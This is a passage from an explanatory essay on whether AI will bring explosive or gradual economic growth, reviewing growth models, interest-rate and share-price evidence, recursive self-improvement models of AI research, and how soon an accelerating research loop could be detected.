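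In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This fast case starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the rate at which the US economy has been growing.

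In the slow case, the model has three possible endings, in which machines eventually do everything, never do 3 per cent of the tasks, or get ever closer to doing everything without finishing. The first ending is explosive and the second is close to stagnation, yet growth is indistinguishable in all three for the next 75 years. Growth statistics alone therefore can't show which course the economy is on in time to be useful, at least if automation proceeds at its historical pace.

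Critics mainly dispute the pace. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor says the fastest case Jones and Tonetti consider has growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040, but expects earlier automation to bring it to at least 30 per cent by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Someone who accepts the weak-link model can still forecast explosive growth if they expect robots to be rewiring old buildings by 2035.

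Software development already shows a bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it.

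However, slow growth wouldn't make AI safe. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits but may bring the dangers forward. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, but an attacker needs to break only one, such as the payments system.

### Large and small forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains probably the best-known small estimate. He took research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of US work tasks and that automating a little under a quarter of those would pay within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27 per cent on such tasks, which comes to 14.4 per cent of their total costs, and so

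gain in productivity = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

This is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that other reasonable data choices raise it to about 0.7 points a year.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, since they describe the tools of 2023. But even if AI could affect 40 per cent of tasks, half of them were worth automating, and the labour savings were 40 per cent, the gain over the decade would be only about 4.3 per cent. His method adds up one-off savings and has no loop in which those savings pay for better AI, so it can't produce an explosion whatever the inputs. It is a sensible way to estimate what existing tools will do in a decade, but it can't test whether such a loop exists.

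Erdil and Besiroglu focus on the loop. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace people across the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They see regulation and tasks still left to humans as possible obstacles. In a report published by Coefficient Giving, Davidson also judges explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, follows the loop in more detail. Investors buy computing power, more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. GATE includes weak links, but its standard settings still produce growth far above anything on record before automation is complete, because AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly. Epoch calculates that investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025 would have been worthwhile. The four largest spenders invested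 about a sixtieth of that. Either investors don't expect a future like GATE's, or the model leaves out obstacles to spending that much, such as the time it takes to build power stations.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the delay to come mainly from users. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting organisations to adopt those products, which requires the organisations to change how they work. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they redesigned their buildings around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

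Current data on AI use are mixed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in about five years, much faster than electricity spread. Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37 per cent. Firms have adopted AI faster than they have learned to profit from it, as happened with early electric motors.

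Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less strongly to AI companies. A laboratory that uses AI to write its own software doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a bank to reorganise, so a fast feedback loop could develop there while the rest of the economy adapts slowly.

### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so their beliefs may be better evidence than forecasts made with no money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for those beliefs in real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and some will want to borrow. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Either expectation makes lenders scarce, so real rates rise.

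The effect is easy to calculate for extreme outcomes. Suppose a bond will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. Investors come to believe there is a probability q that by then they will be either dead or so rich that $1,000 means nothing to them. The bond is worth a fraction q less to them today, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − q) / 30

The yield rises by about 0.7 percentage points if q is 20 per cent, and by 2.3 points if q is 50 per cent. The arithmetic is the same for abundance and extinction, so no one could tell from a high rate which of them investors expected.

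When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. In their view, either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating its likelihood and anyone who knew better could profit.

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds has since risen by about one percentage point, to roughly 2.6 per cent at the end of 2025. If beliefs about AI explained all of that rise, investors would have raised q by somewhat more than a quarter. But many other things affect interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about whether AI is raising the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would hold without temporary disturbances. One policymaker, Stephen Miran, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were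 strongly pushing it down. A 2026 Reuters column noted that long-term bond yields and AI-led share indexes were rising together, and mentioned inflation caused by oil prices. Heavy borrowing to build data centres also raises rates, even if the data centres turn out to be a poor investment.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory itself, because economic growth can bring more of what people already buy or goods that don't exist yet. Someone who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment that adds thirty years to life has a good reason to save for it, which would lower interest rates. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might also save more.

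To isolate the effect of AI news, Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point (Andrews and Farboodi, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, 2025). Under a standard economic model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extinction and extreme abundance as less likely.

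That reading would fit disappointment with the new models. But in an update covering 30 releases up to December 2025, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found that yields fell mainly after releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. This is puzzling, because good news should raise yields if investors expect an explosion. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. This may be part of the answer, though corporate bond yields fell too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates matters further, because it found that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in the other after releases of closed ones.

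The size of the effect is also suspicious. Thirty falls of a tenth of a point would add up to 3 percentage points, yet long-term Treasury yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Something else must have pushed yields up between releases, and with so few releases it is hard to be sure that the same forces didn't affect yields around the releases too. The evidence suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show that they expect explosive growth.

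### Why AI share prices are ambiguous

High prices for AI shares may reflect investors' fear as well as their confidence. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an investor who worries that a sudden leap in AI will make the economy richer and most people poorer. Shares in AI companies would pay off in exactly that case, so people pay extra for them as insurance. Listed shares are the only protection ordinary investors can buy, and it is partial because most AI wealth belongs to founders and early backers, whose stakes aren't for sale to the public.

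In Chen's main example, the leap raises total consumption by half but lowers the typical household's consumption by a quarter. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares for 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8. A risk of extinction narrows the gap between the two multiples, because no investors would be left to receive dividends.

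AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and edited the result. He says in the preface that one of its propositions is incorrect as written. The pricing argument doesn't depend on that proposition and builds on earlier work about investors who fear losing out to new firms. But the numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure how much this fear affects actual prices.

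A high price for AI companies' shares could reflect large expected profits, fear of displacement or overexcitement, as with internet shares in 1999. A low price would also be ambiguous, because AI could transform the economy while its makers earned little if competition passed nearly all the gains on to customers, as Nordhaus found for past inventions.

The table sets the main signs beside the readings described here. The figure for world output is the IMF's forecast.

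| Sign | Explosive course | Gradual course | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | Rises towards 30% a year | Stays near 3% | 3.1% (2026 forecast) |
| US output per hour | Growth rises year after year | Grows by 1 to 3% a year | Up 1.9% over the year to the third quarter of 2025 |
| Income not going to labour, US non-farm business | Rises towards 100% | Stable or drifting slowly | 46.2%, a record (third quarter of 2025) |
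| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1, or machines do every task | Below 1, with weak links remaining | 0.4 to 0.5 (2025 estimate) |
| US private investment | Takes a growing share of output | Takes a steady share | About 18% of output (2025) |
| Capital spending by four large technology companies | Keeps soaring, and output follows | Levels off | $725 billion planned, up 77% (2026) |
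| US firms using AI | Rapid spread, with large effects on profits | Slower spread, with profits lagging | 22% (August 2026) |
| Real yield on 30-year US bonds | Well above past levels | Within its past range | About 2.6% (end of 2025) |
| Bond yields after good AI news | Rise | Little change | Fell (releases up to December 2025) |
| AI share prices | High, unless competition removes the profits | Moderate, unless investors are fearful or overexcited | High (July 2026) |

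## Signs of an explosive or a gradual course in AI research

If AI begins to speed up its own development, AI companies should notice well before national statisticians do. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on a loop that needs no new factories, in which AI systems improve software and the better software lets the same chips do the work of more and better researchers. The group's 22 members include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate their own research.

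The group estimates that once AI systems can do expert research at today's running costs, the chips of one leading developer could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. A workforce of that size would make progress jump, but whether it kept speeding up would depend on how much harder each improvement was than the last.

### The model of automated research

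Most models of the loop start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c E^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, measured here by how much research a given number of chips can do with it, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is 0.5, progress rises only 1.4 times, because the researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a researcher adds the same percentage to A every year, and if it is 1, the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage.

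While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

After A doubles, the next doubling has to add twice as much as the last one. The doubled research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, and the higher level of A multiplies it by 2^(1−β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

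The loop speeds up when λ exceeds β, that is, when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and the loop gradually slows. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time. With the values that Li and colleagues borrow from Chan's group, 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling takes 24 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months.

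How quickly the loop speeds up depends on the difference λ − β, not the ratio r. A λ of 0.70 and a β of 0.505 also give an r of 1.39, but each doubling takes only 13 per cent less time than the last, and the total comes to 36 months instead of 19. In Ord's version of the model, λ is at most 1, on the assumption that extra researchers can duplicate work but don't make one another more productive. A λ of 1.40 looks high by that standard, so I would treat 19 months as the fast end of what an r of 1.39 implies.

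### Estimates of r

During steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled four times while effort doubled three times, r would be about 1.33. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this kind of reasoning to the history of three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan's group calculates that if r stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

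The sum agrees with the doublings above. Nine doublings take 17.3 months, and by the end progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start.

The estimates are very uncertain, however. Chan's group quotes one with a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes. Purely as an illustration, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that interval. The distribution gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. Even if an explosion is likely, its timing is uncertain. If r is above 1, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because an r only just above 1 implies an extremely long one.

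The figures also come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips grew enormously. Nobody has observed r under full automation, and it must eventually fall below 1 because software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a wider loop. Research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. The link through output is the simplest form of the techno-capital loop. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere is enough to produce a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if machines take over the others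 fast enough. But Chan's group points out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much they would slow the rest.

### More researchers or better ones

The basic model treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers. But a thousand weak researchers may never solve a problem that one good researcher can. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The basic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

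Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output that a chip produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks AI can't do limit total research output. With his elasticity of substitution of 0.61, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises total output only about sixfold. If AI can do nine tenths, the limit is about 370-fold.

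Greater capability without greater efficiency isn't enough for explosive growth either. Suppose a company has enough chips to run ten AI researchers for every human researcher. If AI learned to do every research task, the company's research output would rise to eleven times its original level and stay there until the software became more efficient.

An explosion therefore requires both capability returns and efficiency returns above 1. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases.

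That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, since published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. His efficiency returns are also lower than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, though his interval is wide enough to include them all.

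News about AI focuses on new capabilities, which on Tadepalli's numbers are probably improving fast enough already. A fall in the computing power needed for tasks that AI can already do gets much less attention, but is more likely to determine whether the loop sustains itself. His model covers only the computing power used to run AI researchers, not what they need to train models and test ideas.

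### Chips, data and experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it on chips. If the next model uses ten times as much computing power and every experiment has to grow in proportion, chips that used to run a hundred experiments a week can run only ten. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion under those conditions. But it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about how a method works at full size, yet researchers already extrapolate successfully from quite small ones, and more research might improve the extrapolations.

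Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so automated AI research could ease its own compute bottleneck. This is plausible, but the savings would have to keep pace with the demand for experiments, and past savings came while companies were also buying many more chips.

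Data could run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers work around the shortage by having a model make many attempts and learn from those a computer can confirm are correct. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI system can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology much less, because experiments must wait for cells to grow. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at programming and AI research long before they are superhuman at medicine.

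### Generation time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and its successor can't benefit from it until that training is finished. Ord calls the length of one round of the loop its generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research they may last months.

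A fixed generation time rules out a finite-time singularity, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by its own square in every three-month round. It goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. The corresponding differential equation, which assumes that improvements take effect at once, reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has reached 2.

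Even without a singularity, change over those fifteen months would be very fast. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation in which each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce. Any delay prevents the singularity for every value of r. But with a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold about six months later, and a hundred-million-fold about six months after that.

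A true singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who wrote in 1985 about AI researchers running on computers that they improve. If the computers first double in speed after two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and the singularity comes after four years. The size of the improvements hardly matters, because if the rounds shorten fast enough, even gains that shrink slowly from round to round add up to infinity.

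Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions that steer it, but they improve a small part of the whole and soon stop producing gains. Suppose the rounds in Solomonoff's example can't become shorter than a month. They take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, after which computers are 32 times as fast and their speed doubles every month. Growth is then exponential and multiplies speed by 4,096 in a year. If an explosion happens, Ord expects roughly this course, with slow exponential growth, acceleration while machines replace people, fast exponential growth and finally a plateau.

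Companies could also slow the loop by giving some of their AI researchers other work, such as safety research. In the model of Li and colleagues, reassigning a constant share of researchers only postpones the singularity. Reassigning half of them makes the wait about 2.6 times as long. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the share would have to rise with capability, to 47 per cent when A reaches ten times its starting level and 85 per cent when it reaches a thousand times. Even then, safety research might not keep up, because its ideas may become harder to find at a faster rate than those in capabilities research.

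### How late an explosion would be recognised

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an accelerating loop from steady exponential progress. They make the task as easy as they can. Improvements arrive at random moments, and each raises A by the same percentage. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the average rate at the start, and only has to decide whether that rate has stayed constant or has been rising by a known factor with each improvement since the first. The observer decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance, and must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

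Their illustration uses λ − β = 0.39, the value from the doublings above. If each improvement is 10 per cent, the arrival rate rises by 3.8 per cent after each one. For small steps, the number of improvements the observer needs is roughly

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of 1.1, or 0.0372. That gives 29, and the exact calculation gives 30. By then A has grown by a factor of 1.1³⁰, which is about 17, and improvements arrive three times as often as at the start. On average 11.4 months have passed, and the singularity is 5.6 months away.

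The size of the improvements makes a large difference:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Average months passed | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer still has most of the time left if progress comes in many small steps, but gets proof only about a week before the end if it comes in a few large ones.

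Real observers would do worse with the same record. Li and colleagues suspect but haven't proved that someone who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. With steps of 10 per cent that means 48, by which time A has grown nearly a hundredfold and about three months remain. Someone who doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be can't rely on any fixed number, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none. A regulator who checked after every improvement would also get more false alarms.

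No one sees improvements arrive one by one, either. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model, and a day later it had to withdraw three because of a sign error. It is easier to count manuscripts than to decide which are advances, and the same is true of changes to a training program. But people inside a company know things that Li's observer doesn't, such as whether AI systems or people thought of the latest improvements.

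A response also takes time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to prepare and should be in place before the singularity with 95 per cent probability. Li and colleagues calculate that, when progress comes in doublings, work on it has to begin while the expected time to the next doubling is still at least 5.6 months. Their illustration starts from 4.5 months, so work on the safeguard would have to begin before the loop does. The dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but they suggest that anyone who waits for statistical proof will respond late.

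### What the measurements show so far

The most quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time.

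Progress has evidently become faster, but in an explosion the doubling time would have to keep falling, not just fall once. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold every year. If the doubling time instead started at four months and fell by 24 per cent with each doubling, as in the illustration, the sixth doubling would begin about a year from now and take only one month.

METR's present tasks can't show whether that is happening. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more. Longer tasks are expensive to create because skilled people have to complete them for comparison. If the horizon doubled every four months for one more year, it would reach 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

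Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has no such ceiling yet. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The index then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. On this scale, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since.

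But a steady rise on one scale can be an acceleration on another. Ord's example is chess, where computers have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale used to rank players. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The next table shows a hypothetical AI system whose odds of solving the problems in a test double every four months.

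| Month | Odds of success | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | – |
| 12 | 8 to 99 | 7.5% | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 64 to 99 | 39.3% | 31.8 points |
| 36 | 512 to 99 | 83.8% | 44.5 points |
| 48 | 4,096 to 99 | 97.6% | 13.8 points |

The score appears to explode in the second and third years and slow down in the fourth, although the system's progress has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, the same record is a straight line.

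Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the growth exponent from public benchmark data. They claim that the estimate stays the same under any rescaling of the individual results that preserves their order. That can't be right, because taking the logarithm preserves order but turns exponential growth, which has an exponent of 1, into linear growth, which has an exponent of 0. Ord points out that a true singularity is harder to remove by rescaling, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite on the same date. But this helps only if the process can be observed all the way to that date.

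### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for some caution.

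These figures measure automation, and research can be highly automated without being much faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74 per cent as long, making it about a third faster. The gain could be larger if people used the time saved for more valuable work, or smaller if they spent it checking the AI's output. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is still striking, because the possible speed-up grows steeply as automation nears 100 per cent. On the same assumptions, automating 90 per cent of the work would make it ten times as fast.

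Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured its research agents running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Running time doesn't measure output, however, and OpenAI notes that growing computing power makes the agents' effect hard to isolate and that people still have to steer them. GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which doesn't fit easily with a feedback loop that is already accelerating.

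Chan's group, drawing on *The economics of recursive self-improvement* by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026), concludes that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level. I find the first conclusion better supported than the second, because a steady line on Epoch's index is what we would expect below that level, while the second depends on estimates of r that could easily be wrong.

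Even a clear acceleration could have causes other than self-improvement. Companies have been spending far more on chips every year, and the extra chips alone would speed up progress. Similarly, OpenAI's pauses in training this summer and autumn could slow its measured progress even without diminishing returns.

To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how much progress each laboratory makes for a given amount of computing power and human work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mainly benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, or whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Estimating r properly also requires figures on how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The companies have those figures, but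 current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses for its own research or don't specify which figures it must report.
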